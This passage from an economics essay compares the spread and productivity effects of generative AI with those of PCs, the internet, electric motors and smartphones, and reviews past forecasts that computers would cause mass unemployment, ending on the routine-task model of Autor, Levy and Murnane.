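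AI seems to be an extreme case of this pattern, with almost no delay in arrival and very uneven use. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic compared each country's share of the use of Claude, the company's chatbot, with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of population, and Nigeria's was a fifth of its share. These ratios are only a rough guide to AI use, because Claude is one product and not the most popular.

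Schooling divides users within countries as well. In the United States, Bick and colleagues found that workers with degrees were about twice as likely as others to use AI at work in 2024, and the same had been true of PCs in 1984. (Men were ahead with AI, whereas women had been ahead with PCs, because so many secretaries used them.)

A European study found a more encouraging result, with a smaller education gap for generative AI than for the internet at similar levels of use. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026) matched each country's rate of AI use in 2025 to the year in which about the same share of its people had used the internet. In Hungary, 29.6 percent of people used generative AI in 2025, and 27.7 percent had used the internet in 2004. Among Hungarians with higher education, 45 percent used AI and 68 percent had used the internet,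 compared with 22 percent and 12.5 percent of those with the least schooling. Across the 16 countries that Watanabe could match, the median gap between the two groups was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. The gap was smaller for AI in 15 of the 16 countries.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Far more Europeans have degrees now than in 2004, and when Watanabe matched the years in ways that account for this, AI's advantage fell from about 28 points to 10 or 11, in a smaller set of countries. When he measured the gap as a ratio instead of a difference, the narrowing did not hold in all his checks. He also had to leave out most of northern and western Europe because the internet was already too widespread there when the surveys began. The surveys asked only whether people had used AI in the past three months, so a teenager who tried it once for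 homework counts the same as an engineer who uses it all day. Teenagers also count as people with little education because they have not finished school.

### "Deployment is not diffusion"

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most talk of AI's rapid spread confuses access with use. They say that companies can now give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability almost at once, but that diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. For example, nearly a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

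They are especially critical of a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months while other services take years. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter weren't much use until a person's friends joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. The chart mostly reflects curiosity, which can fade. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but turned out to be, in their words, "something of a dud".

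This criticism of the chart is sound, and Epoch AI, which cites the same 100 million figure, would have a stronger case without that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once curious people had tried it, taking a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, but the slowdown did not last. Epoch AI reports that weekly users rose from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August, and Evans's figure for May 2026 was above 900 million. ChatGPT was still adding 50 million users a month in its third year, so Threads is a poor guide to its growth.

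Their figure for thinking models also needs care. They mention in the same essay that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model for each question automatically, so much of the obstacle was that few people opened the menu to choose one themselves. A company can fix that much faster than anyone can fix a hospital's procedures.

Even if the deeper changes are slow, AI feels much faster than the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed this feeling to a bias towards whatever change people are living through, but then changed their minds. They recall that in the 1990s people heard about the internet years before they could afford it. By the time they bought a PC and a dial-up connection, many had already practised at work or at a friend's house, and there were few websites to visit anyway. High prices and the scarcity of websites spread people's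 decisions about using the internet over time. A new AI capability becomes available to everybody on the same day, and each person has to decide at once whether to use it, under some pressure not to fall behind. They think losing the earlier delay has made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel dramatically faster. Their explanation of the feeling is convincing, but they offer no measurement to support "slightly", and surveys of adoption suggest that the difference has been large, at least for first use.

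### Daily use, work and firms in 2026

The 2026 figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on depth of use. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. Since 62 percent of working-age adults use it at all, about 15 percent use it daily. Regular use can also stay nearly flat while adoption grows. In polls of registered voters between June and November 2025, Epoch AI found that the share using AI at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5 to 38.9 percent.

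At work the pattern is similar. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Dividing the second share by the first suggests that the proportion of work hours in which the typical weekly user used AI rose by only about a tenth. Most of the growth came from new users. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists one survey that recorded a fall in work use.

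AI use looks even shallower when measured by task. The St. Louis Fed reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, which is remarkably broad use for such a new technology. But fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. Even among computer and information research scientists, 87 percent of whom use AI, different people use it for different parts of the job.

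These figures show that AI use is shallow, but not that it is shallower than PC use was in 1984. Bick and colleagues copied a 1984 survey question about whether people used a computer, which did not cover how many hours they used it or for which tasks. A clerk who looked up one stock number a day counted as a computer user. So there is earlier data for judging whether AI is spreading faster, but little for judging whether it is spreading less deeply.

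Firms have taken up AI more slowly than their employees. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they used AI in any business function, rather than only to produce goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). Even so, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of firms using AI at about 18 percent at the end of 2025, when 41 percent of individuals said they used it for work. *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (Your AI Reference, 2026) reports that the share was 19.8 percent by May 2026, with 37 percent among firms of 250 people or more and almost no change among the smallest.

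Part of the gap is arithmetic, because the Census Bureau counts a two-person bakery and a bank as one firm each. The gap also reflects a real difference, because some workers use AI without waiting for their employer to provide it. Of the people in Epoch AI's poll who had used AI in the past week, 36 percent had used it for work, but only 18 percent said their job gave them access to a chatbot. Executives answering a survey would miss much of this use. Executives expect little change in adoption. In a mid-2026 survey of executives in seven countries, the answers implied that a net 4 percent of firms would start using AI over the next three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

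### What an existing network speeds up

In the Harvard Gazette interview *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming suggested that generative AI spread quickly because the PC and the internet were already there as "base layers". No earlier wave had this advantage on the same scale. An American who wanted a PC in 1981 had to buy an expensive machine, and one who wanted the internet in 1995 needed a computer, a modem and a contract with a service provider. In 2022 nearly every working-age American lived in a home with internet access, and ChatGPT was free and took instructions in plain English.

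AI spread quickly partly because the equipment it needs had already been put in place over forty years, as people took up the earlier technologies. This also affects what forecasters can infer from adoption rates. Bick and colleagues point out that equal adoption of the PC and AI at work does not imply equal benefits. An employer who spent thousands of dollars on a PC in 1984 presumably expected a good return, while someone can open a free chatbot expecting very little. A quarter of workers using PCs was therefore stronger evidence of usefulness than a quarter using ChatGPT.

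The existing network also speeds up the uptake of improvements. PC owners had to buy a new machine to get a big improvement, but Epoch AI found that developers who pay to build on Anthropic's models move almost all their use to the newest one within two months of its release. Once a firm has connected its software to a model, switching to a better one takes little work.

The existing network speeds up access to AI much more than it speeds up the steps that follow. Firms still have to invest in training, data and reorganisation, as they did with PCs. Individuals still have to learn what AI is good for, which seems to take time. The St. Louis Fed found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. Rules and the consequences of mistakes also limit its use in some of the jobs that look most suitable. Their tasks suggest that 61 percent of medical secretaries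 would use AI, but 17 percent do, probably because they handle private records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, who spend far less of the day at a screen, 49 percent use it.

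## The delay before productivity rises

People can use a technology widely and even heavily without the economy becoming noticeably more productive. In July 1987, when offices had been buying IBM PCs for six years, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Reed College, *Case of the Day*). This offhand remark became the leading economic puzzle of the late twentieth century almost overnight, according to David (2000) in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. If computers did not show up in the productivity statistics for years, weak figures today may be poor evidence of AI's effects.

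### The Solow paradox

Economists measure productivity in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* reports that American labour productivity grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2 percent between 1979 and 1997. Output per hour doubles in 21 years at the first rate and in 58 years at the second. Total factor productivity growth fell from 2.2 percent a year to 0.3 percent.

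This slowdown began before mass-market PCs went on sale, so PCs cannot have caused it. The puzzle is why computers took so long to end it.

Part of the answer is that "everywhere" was an exaggeration. The New York Review of Books put the share of American workers using a computer in mid-1987 at one in four, which is probably a little low, since a government survey had already found that share in 1984. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists among the common explanations that computers were a small part of the economy's total stock of equipment and buildings. David cites a calculation by the economist Daniel Sichel that shows how much this matters. Between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year, but it earned only about 0.9 percent of national income. Software grew by 15 percent and earned 0.7 percent. Multiplying each growth rate by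 its share of income gives

(17 × 0.009) + (15 × 0.007) = 0.26 percentage points of growth a year.

Even very fast growth in something so small could add little to the whole economy. David accepts the arithmetic but says that it does not explain the collapse in total factor productivity. He also points out that the United States had gone through a similar period of rapid invention and slow total factor productivity growth between the 1830s and the 1880s, while its firms were installing heavy machinery.

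### What factories did with electric motors

David had offered his own answer in 1990, in a paper that compared the computer with the electric dynamo. Its central claim, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, is that factories electrified slowly because it was unprofitable to replace steam- and water-powered plants that still worked. The supporting engineering history comes largely from Devine (1983), *From Shafts to Wires*.

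In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

Manufacturers first used electricity to drive machines in about 1883. For the next decade, most replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now take its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed.

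In the 1890s some firms began to use "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors. A manager could shut down one department without stopping the others, and the factory typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel for power usually made up between half a percent and 3 percent of the cost of production, so even a 25 percent saving on fuel lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

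The large gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor and the machines were arranged in the order of the work. With no shafts overhead, owners could also run cranes anywhere in the building and put up lighter roofs. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched. Output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were success stories told at engineers' meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller, but it was clearly much larger than the saving on coal.

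Engineers knew this in 1901, but factories took another twenty years to act on it, partly because unit drive needed motors with five to seven times the total capacity, since each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and that firms had little reason to scrap working factories until the investment boom of the 1920s. Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, a quarter in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

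Productivity rose faster after the rebuilding. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, and output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that had electrified most. By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years.

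David and Wright attribute the surge to two largely independent developments, electrification and a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to prices in about a decade. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Ristuccia and Solomou's finding that electricity brought no general boost across five countries fits this explanation better than one based on electricity alone. The history of the electric motor is therefore good evidence that productivity gains come only after firms reorganise, but poor evidence of how long the delay usually lasts or how large the gains will be. The delays for electricity and computers also differed. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that productivity slowed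 more in the computer era than in the electrical era.

### The productivity J-curve

David argues that the delay was real. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with a motor were not much more productive, and the statistics correctly showed this. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that the statistics also mismeasure productivity in a predictable way while firms are reorganising.

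Their argument starts from growth accounting, the standard method for finding the sources of growth:

output growth = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + total factor productivity growth.

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1.5 percent, and capital earns a third of income and labour the other two thirds. Capital then accounts for one percentage point of the growth and labour for another, which leaves one point for total factor productivity. Because total factor productivity is calculated as the remainder, any error in measuring output or inputs ends up in it.

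Suppose a firm's employees work 100 hours and produce 100 units. If the firm moves 10 of those hours from production to reorganisation, such as training people and redesigning how it handles orders, output falls to 90 units while hours stay at 100, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The 10 hours still build an asset. If the same people had spent them building a warehouse, the national accounts would have counted the warehouse as output. But accountants treat most training and redesign as a running cost, so this asset does not appear in the accounts.

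The next year everyone goes back to production, and with the new system the firm makes 102 units. Measured productivity rises 13 percent, from 0.90 to 1.02 units an hour. Most of that rise comes from moving the 10 hours back to work whose output is measured. Output per hour really is 2 percent higher than at the start, but the extra 2 units are the return on an asset that took 10 hours to build, just as rent is the return on a warehouse. Because the statistics leave that asset out of the inputs, the 2 units show up as higher total factor productivity. Measured productivity, which was too low while the firm was building the system, is now too high. On a graph it dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly like a letter J.

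For a whole economy, the paper reduces this to one formula:

true minus measured productivity growth = *m* × *s* × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock).

Here *s* is measured investment in the new technology as a share of output, and *m* is the value of the uncounted assets that accompany each dollar of that investment. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 2 percent and *m* is 2. While the technology is new, investment might grow by 30 percent a year and the stock by 10 percent. The statistics then understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × 20, or 0.8 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 5 percent while the stock's growth stays at 10 percent, the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.2 points a year. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms keep reorganising.

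Estimating *m* is hard because, by definition, nobody has counted these assets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its training, software and procedures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value, with a margin of error from roughly $4 to $20. Applying the method to software, hardware and research, they calculate that true total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017.

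These estimates depend on investors valuing companies correctly. When a bubble inflates the share prices of technology companies, the method counts the excess as hidden capital, and the years it covers include the dot-com boom. The accounting logic is sound, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

### How computers paid off

Evidence that computers raised productivity appeared in individual firms before it appeared in the national figures. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994, during the productivity paradox. Firms that bought more computers gained about as much over one year as one would expect from any sensible investment, but up to five times as much over five to seven years. The computers had not changed much in the meantime, so the most likely explanation is that the firms had learned to use them and had made other changes.

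The $11.80 figure comes from a later study by the two economists and Shinkyu Yang, which looked at what those other things were. Firms with many computers tended to rely more on teams, define jobs more broadly and leave more decisions to ordinary employees. Investors valued firms that combined these practices with computers more highly than one would expect from either alone. Better-run firms may be more likely to adopt both, so this does not prove that reorganisation caused the gains, but it fits well with what happened in the electrified factories.

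National labour productivity began to grow faster in about 1995. It had grown by about 1.5 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s. From 1995 to 2004 it grew by nearly 3 percent a year, as Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago writes in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026).

The Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the late-1990s pickup in productivity growth to information technology. Part of that contribution came from the computer and chip industries, which were making much better products at lower prices, and the rest came from other firms buying those products. Kevin Stiroh, then at the New York Fed, checked this by comparing industries and found that virtually all of the acceleration came from those that either made information technology or used it most intensively.

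The surge is harder to attribute to a particular wave. It began 18 years after the first mass-market PCs and 14 years after IBM's, which suggests a long delay for the PC. But it began in the same year that the internet opened fully to commerce, so crediting the internet would mean that wave had no delay. More likely, firms were benefiting from computers they had already bought, and networks then made those computers more useful. The statistics don't show how much of the surge came from each.

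Economists were also slow to recognise the surge. In January 2000, when it was already half over, David described optimistic academic economists as waiting to see whether the improvement was merely cyclical. He was a "cautious optimist" who had argued for ten years that such a revival was likely. The official figures he used still showed labour productivity growing by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996.

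### The slowdown while smartphones spread

The surge ended in about 2004. US labour productivity grew by around 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, half the rate of the boom. Growth slowed in other countries too. In slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Australia, growth fell from 2.2 to 1.2 percent a year.

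The slowdown began in 2004, so neither the iPhone nor the financial crisis of 2008 can have started it. But over the following decade most adults in these countries bought a smartphone, and productivity growth did not recover. Forecasters therefore have no clear productivity surge from mobile phones to extrapolate. Counting from the first commercial mobile networks in 1983 does not help much, because ordinary mobile phones and the internet both spread during the boom of 1995 to 2004, and nobody can separate their effects in the national totals.

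Productivity growth might have been even slower without smartphones. One could also argue that smartphones did raise it, but after a delay. American productivity growth picked up in 2022, fifteen years after the iPhone came out, and the PC took about as long to have an effect. Arguments of this kind are unreliable, because if the assumed delay is flexible enough, almost any boom can be attributed to almost any earlier technology.

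### Three rival explanations

To use this history, a forecaster needs to know why productivity grew slowly. The gains may have been delayed, the statistics may have missed them, the gains may have run out, or the technology may never have been very powerful.

Mismeasurement explains some of the weak productivity growth, but not most of it. Statistics always miss some output, but this lowers measured growth only if the missed share rises. Smartphones may have raised it by bringing many free services that GDP leaves out. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work by Syverson showing that such errors were probably too small to account for the slowdown after 2004.

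Their own adjustment for hidden investment does not fully explain the slowdown either. If official statistics understated the level of productivity by 11.3 percent in 2004 and 15.9 percent in 2017, they understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points over that period. Labour productivity growth had fallen by about 1.5 points. The two measures are not identical, but the comparison suggests that the J-curve for software, hardware and research accounts for perhaps a fifth of the slowdown.

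Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether early investment in AI could have hidden growth. American GDP grew by 0.55 percentage points a year less in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, a shortfall of about $107 billion in output in 2017. Companies had invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016. To explain the whole shortfall, they would have had to make another $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment for each of those dollars. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this was possible for 2017, but AI spending had been far too small to explain the earlier years.

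The explanation that the gains ran out fits the years after 2004 better. A retailer can replace paper stock records with a computer system only once, so the gain is one-time, like the light bulb's. It does not explain the years before 1995, when most firms had yet to make the change.

The claim that the technology was weak is more plausible for the smartphone, at least at work, than for the PC. Brynjolfsson and colleagues associate this pessimistic view of recent technology with the economist Robert Gordon. For the PC, the firm-level studies and the industry pattern of the late 1990s are strong evidence against it. But by 2007 most office workers already had a computer and an internet connection on their desks, so a smartphone mainly let them do some of the same things elsewhere. Delay is therefore a good explanation for the PC before 1995 but a doubtful one for mobile phones.

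### AI and productivity up to late 2026

American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. In his essay, Syverson puts the rate since mid-2022 at about 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent before the pandemic. If this faster growth lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than it otherwise would have been. That would be a substantial gain, but productivity growth has accelerated less than it did in the computer boom.

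The latest figures are consistent with this. US productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, though by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annualised rate assumes that one quarter's growth continues for a year, so it exaggerates short-term changes. The rise from the same quarter a year earlier is more useful, and it was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

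AI probably did not start the acceleration, which began in mid-2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when investment in AI was very small relative to the economy. Syverson notes that Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. Carollo and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve, find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects things that came before generative AI. Productivity grew 2.1 percent in the latest year, no faster than the average since 2022, although far more people now use AI at work.

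Comparisons between industries established that computers had raised productivity, but they are less clear for AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found that a few industries accounted for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that used more AI had grown faster, but this explained little of the overall improvement. Syverson compared each industry's AI use in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth since before the pandemic. Industries that used more AI tended to have larger increases, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. It was weakened by retail, whose contribution rose a great deal although it used little AI. Without retail the relationship was more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern makes the result less reliable.

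Other measures give mixed evidence. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, had to estimate AI's effect indirectly because the national accounts have no line for it. Their baseline model suggests that AI raises productivity. Frey (2026), an economist at Oxford, prefers a San Francisco Fed measure in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. It showed growth of just 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025. He compares this with a headline rate of 1.8 percent, but that was the annualised figure for one quarter. The headline figure for the full year was 2.5 percent, as Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported from the official release, so the gap was wider than he suggests. Frey also argues that checking AI's work will keep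 its effect below that of computers.

### Why the figures cannot yet tell a delay from a small effect

A rough calculation suggests that AI's effect on national productivity should still be small. Suppose that AI raised output by 10 percent in the 6.3 percent of work hours in which people were using it by mid-2026. National output would be about 0.6 percent higher, which adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of productivity growth over the current business cycle by about as much, from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, mainly because it had counted too many hours of work.

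If AI raised output in those hours by 30 percent instead, it would add about 0.5 percentage points a year, which would be most of the improvement since the 2010s. Economists might expect to notice that, but they would still have to separate it from whatever started the acceleration before ChatGPT existed.

Working out AI's eventual effect from these figures is harder still. If AI follows the PC, with little measured gain for fifteen years and then a decade of rapid growth, its measured effect after four years should be close to zero. The same is true if AI never does much for productivity, so a figure near zero should not favor either view. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) similarly says that the minimal effect so far is to be expected while adoption is low. Syverson goes further and says that even persistently slow growth alongside wide use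 would not show that AI was having no effect, because a J-curve can hide gains for well over a decade.

He is right about the accounting, but ten years of bad figures don't support his argument just because it can explain them. The current figures also don't show the dip that the J-curve predicts, since productivity has been growing faster than before. Firms may be spending too little on reorganisation to cause a visible dip, or another source of growth may be hiding it.

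The figures show that AI has not yet transformed the economy. Syverson mentions boosters who expect it to raise productivity growth by 5 to 10 percentage points a year, an effect too large for data revisions to hide. In July 2026 a note from the Federal Reserve (2026) contrasted the strong reaction of financial markets to news about AI with the limited signs of broad change in output and employment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had argued before ChatGPT that such a contrast is normal when a technology is forcing the economy to restructure, because investors price in future gains before they appear in the statistics. That is true, but investors can overestimate those gains, as they did with internet companies in early 2000.

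People who expect a delay can make their view testable by naming a date by which productivity should rise. Brynjolfsson and Gordon have done this with a $400 bet on how fast productivity will grow this decade (Marketplace, *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025). Better evidence may come sooner from individual firms, as it did with computers. If firms that retrained their staff and redesigned their work around AI in 2024 and 2025 are much more productive than similar firms by about 2030, the case for a delay will be much stronger, regardless of the national figures.

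## What PCs, the internet and mobile phones did to jobs

Output per hour rose unusually slowly in the 1980s. If computers had been replacing workers in large numbers, it would have risen quickly, because fewer people would have been producing the same goods and services. Yet the gloomiest forecasts about computers and jobs date from just before and during that decade.

People feared that machines would take jobs before the PC existed. VoxEU's *The race between machines and humans* quotes John Maynard Keynes warning of "technological unemployment" in 1930. Autor recounts in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that by 1964 worries about automation were strong enough for President Lyndon Johnson to appoint a commission. It concluded that automation was much like earlier technical change and that governments could prevent unemployment by keeping demand growing. Zeman (1979), in *The Impacts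 of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada*, credited the commission with ending the American debate for more than a decade. He thought the alarmists of the 1950s had expected changes within a few years that would take decades. But he also set out the case that the microchip was different, because it was spreading seven to ten times faster than any earlier technology.

### Forecasts of mass unemployment

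Simon Nora and Alain Minc, two French civil servants, wrote the most influential of the new forecasts in a 1978 report for their president. Its English edition, *The Computerization of Society* (Nora and Minc, 1980), estimated that computers would let banks and insurers do without about 30 percent of their jobs within ten years. It explained that banks would not dismiss people, but would mainly avoid hiring those they would otherwise have needed as demand grew. French banks had been adding 5 to 10 percent to their staff each year. At 5 percent, a bank with 100 employees would have had 163 after ten years, and 30 percent fewer is 114, so on this reading the forecast allowed for a bank's staff to keep growing.

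Other writers dropped the qualification. In Zeman's summary, 30 percent of bank and insurance employees would be redundant. Two French critics, Carré and La Moigne, applied the 30 percent to all 12 million people they expected to work in services by 1985. They arrived at about four million unemployed on top of the existing 1.4 million, and concluded that the figure could not be trusted. Nora and Minc had said only that intuition pointed to a similar effect across services, which nobody could yet measure. France had well under three million unemployed in 1985.

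British forecasters made bolder claims about the whole economy. Clive Jenkins and Barry Sherman, who wrote *The Collapse of Work* (1979), were officials of a white-collar union whose posters warned that one chip could replace 800 office workers. The table compares their forecast and three others that Zeman collected with what happened in Britain.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
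| University of Warwick (1978) | 10% unemployment by 1982 | About 11% |
| Barron and Curnow | 16% unemployment by 1990 | About 7% |
| Jenkins and Sherman (1979) | 25% unemployment, or 5 million people, by 1990 | About 7%, or 2 million people |
| Stonier (1979) | At most 10% of the population in work within 30 years | Nearly half in 2009 |

The Warwick figure was close, but the deep recession Britain had just been through explains the rise in unemployment much better than microchips do. Unemployment fell by about a third between 1982 and 1990, as PCs spread through offices.

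The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made a more careful argument and gave no date. In a 1983 chapter that Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he wrote that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He compared such workers with horses. A farmer could make a horse cheaper than a tractor by cutting its ration of oats, but tractors kept improving and a horse needs a minimum amount of food. Wage cuts could likewise delay the replacement of workers but not prevent it. Other industries did not take on the horses that farms stopped using. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the American horse population fell by 85 percent between 1910 and 1960.

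But a displaced clerk can learn other work, whereas a horse has little to offer except its strength. People also spend their rising incomes on services provided by other people. Leontief knew this, but he thought the shift towards services had to slow once they made up most of the economy. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also observed that people, unlike horses, can vote, and he hoped they would vote for shorter working hours and income support.

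American unemployment was above 10 percent in September 1982, when Leontief warned in Scientific American of its steady rise. He soon softened his view. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), Leontief and Duchin traced the effects of automation industry by industry and concluded that, under certain conditions, it would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that unemployment had fallen to 5.5 percent or lower several times since 1982, but that Leontief was right to expect growing inequality.

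Jeremy Rifkin revived the alarm with *The End of Work* in 1995. In *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?*, published in Mother Jones that year, he wrote that automation could displace as many as 90 million of America's 124 million workers. He listed occupations headed for "virtual extinction", including secretaries, bank tellers, librarians and telephone operators. After the 1996 election, Harris told him in *Jeremy Rifkin* that American unemployment was falling. Rifkin replied that the true rate was 13.5 percent, because the official rate left out people who had given up looking for work. He also said that the jobs of secretaries, tellers and shop workers would probably be gone in five years.

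In 2000 the official unemployment rate was 4 percent, the lowest in three decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* puts total American employment at 170.3 million in 2025, far above Rifkin's figure of 124 million, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Secretaries and administrative assistants held more than three million of those jobs. Rifkin was right about telephone operators, who held only 3,500 jobs.

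Rifkin had considered the main objection, the economist Laura Tyson's argument that new technologies would lead to products and jobs nobody could yet foresee. After a television debate with him, she pointed out that the car had eliminated some jobs in the buggy trade but created many more on the assembly line. He called this compelling but thought that factories with almost no workers would make the new products. He was partly right about factories. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) found that American manufacturing had lost five million jobs in three decades, some of them because of imports. But employment grew faster than average in the three broad groups of occupations that used computers most.

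### Routine and nonroutine tasks

To explain this pattern, we need to know which work computers took over. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) start from tasks rather than whole jobs. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, which is very close to Leontief's description of replaceable work. Adding up a column of figures and fitting a windscreen on an assembly line are both routine. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down, and here they quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell."

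Computers replace people in routine tasks. They also make people who do nonroutine analysis and communication more productive, because those people use the results of routine work. A lawyer who can search every past case in minutes can build a better argument. Computers have less effect on nonroutine manual work such as cleaning, because they can't do it or help much with it.

Autor and colleagues express the main part of this in one equation:

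output = (*R* + *C*)^(1 − β) × *N*^β

Here *R* is routine labour, *C* is computer capital, *N* is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine labour matters. Because *R* and *C* are added together, employers will pay no more for a unit of routine labour than for a computer that does the same work. Routine pay therefore falls in step with the price of computing. Cheaper computing also raises *C*, which makes each unit of nonroutine labour more valuable.

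Suppose that β is one half and that the price of computing falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Pay for a unit of routine work also falls from 0.50 to 0.25, while pay for a unit of nonroutine work rises from 0.50 to 1.00. A bookkeeper who can do either 8 units of routine work or 4 of nonroutine work a day used to earn 4 from routine work. It now pays her 2, so she switches to nonroutine work and still earns 4. A colleague who can do 8 units of routine work but only 1 of nonroutine work keeps doing routine work, and his pay falls from 4 to 2. A manager who does 6 units of nonroutine work sees her pay double, from 3 to 6.

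The model can explain changes in pay and in how workers are distributed across occupations. But because the economists assume that everyone keeps working, it is not evidence that Leontief was wrong about unemployment.

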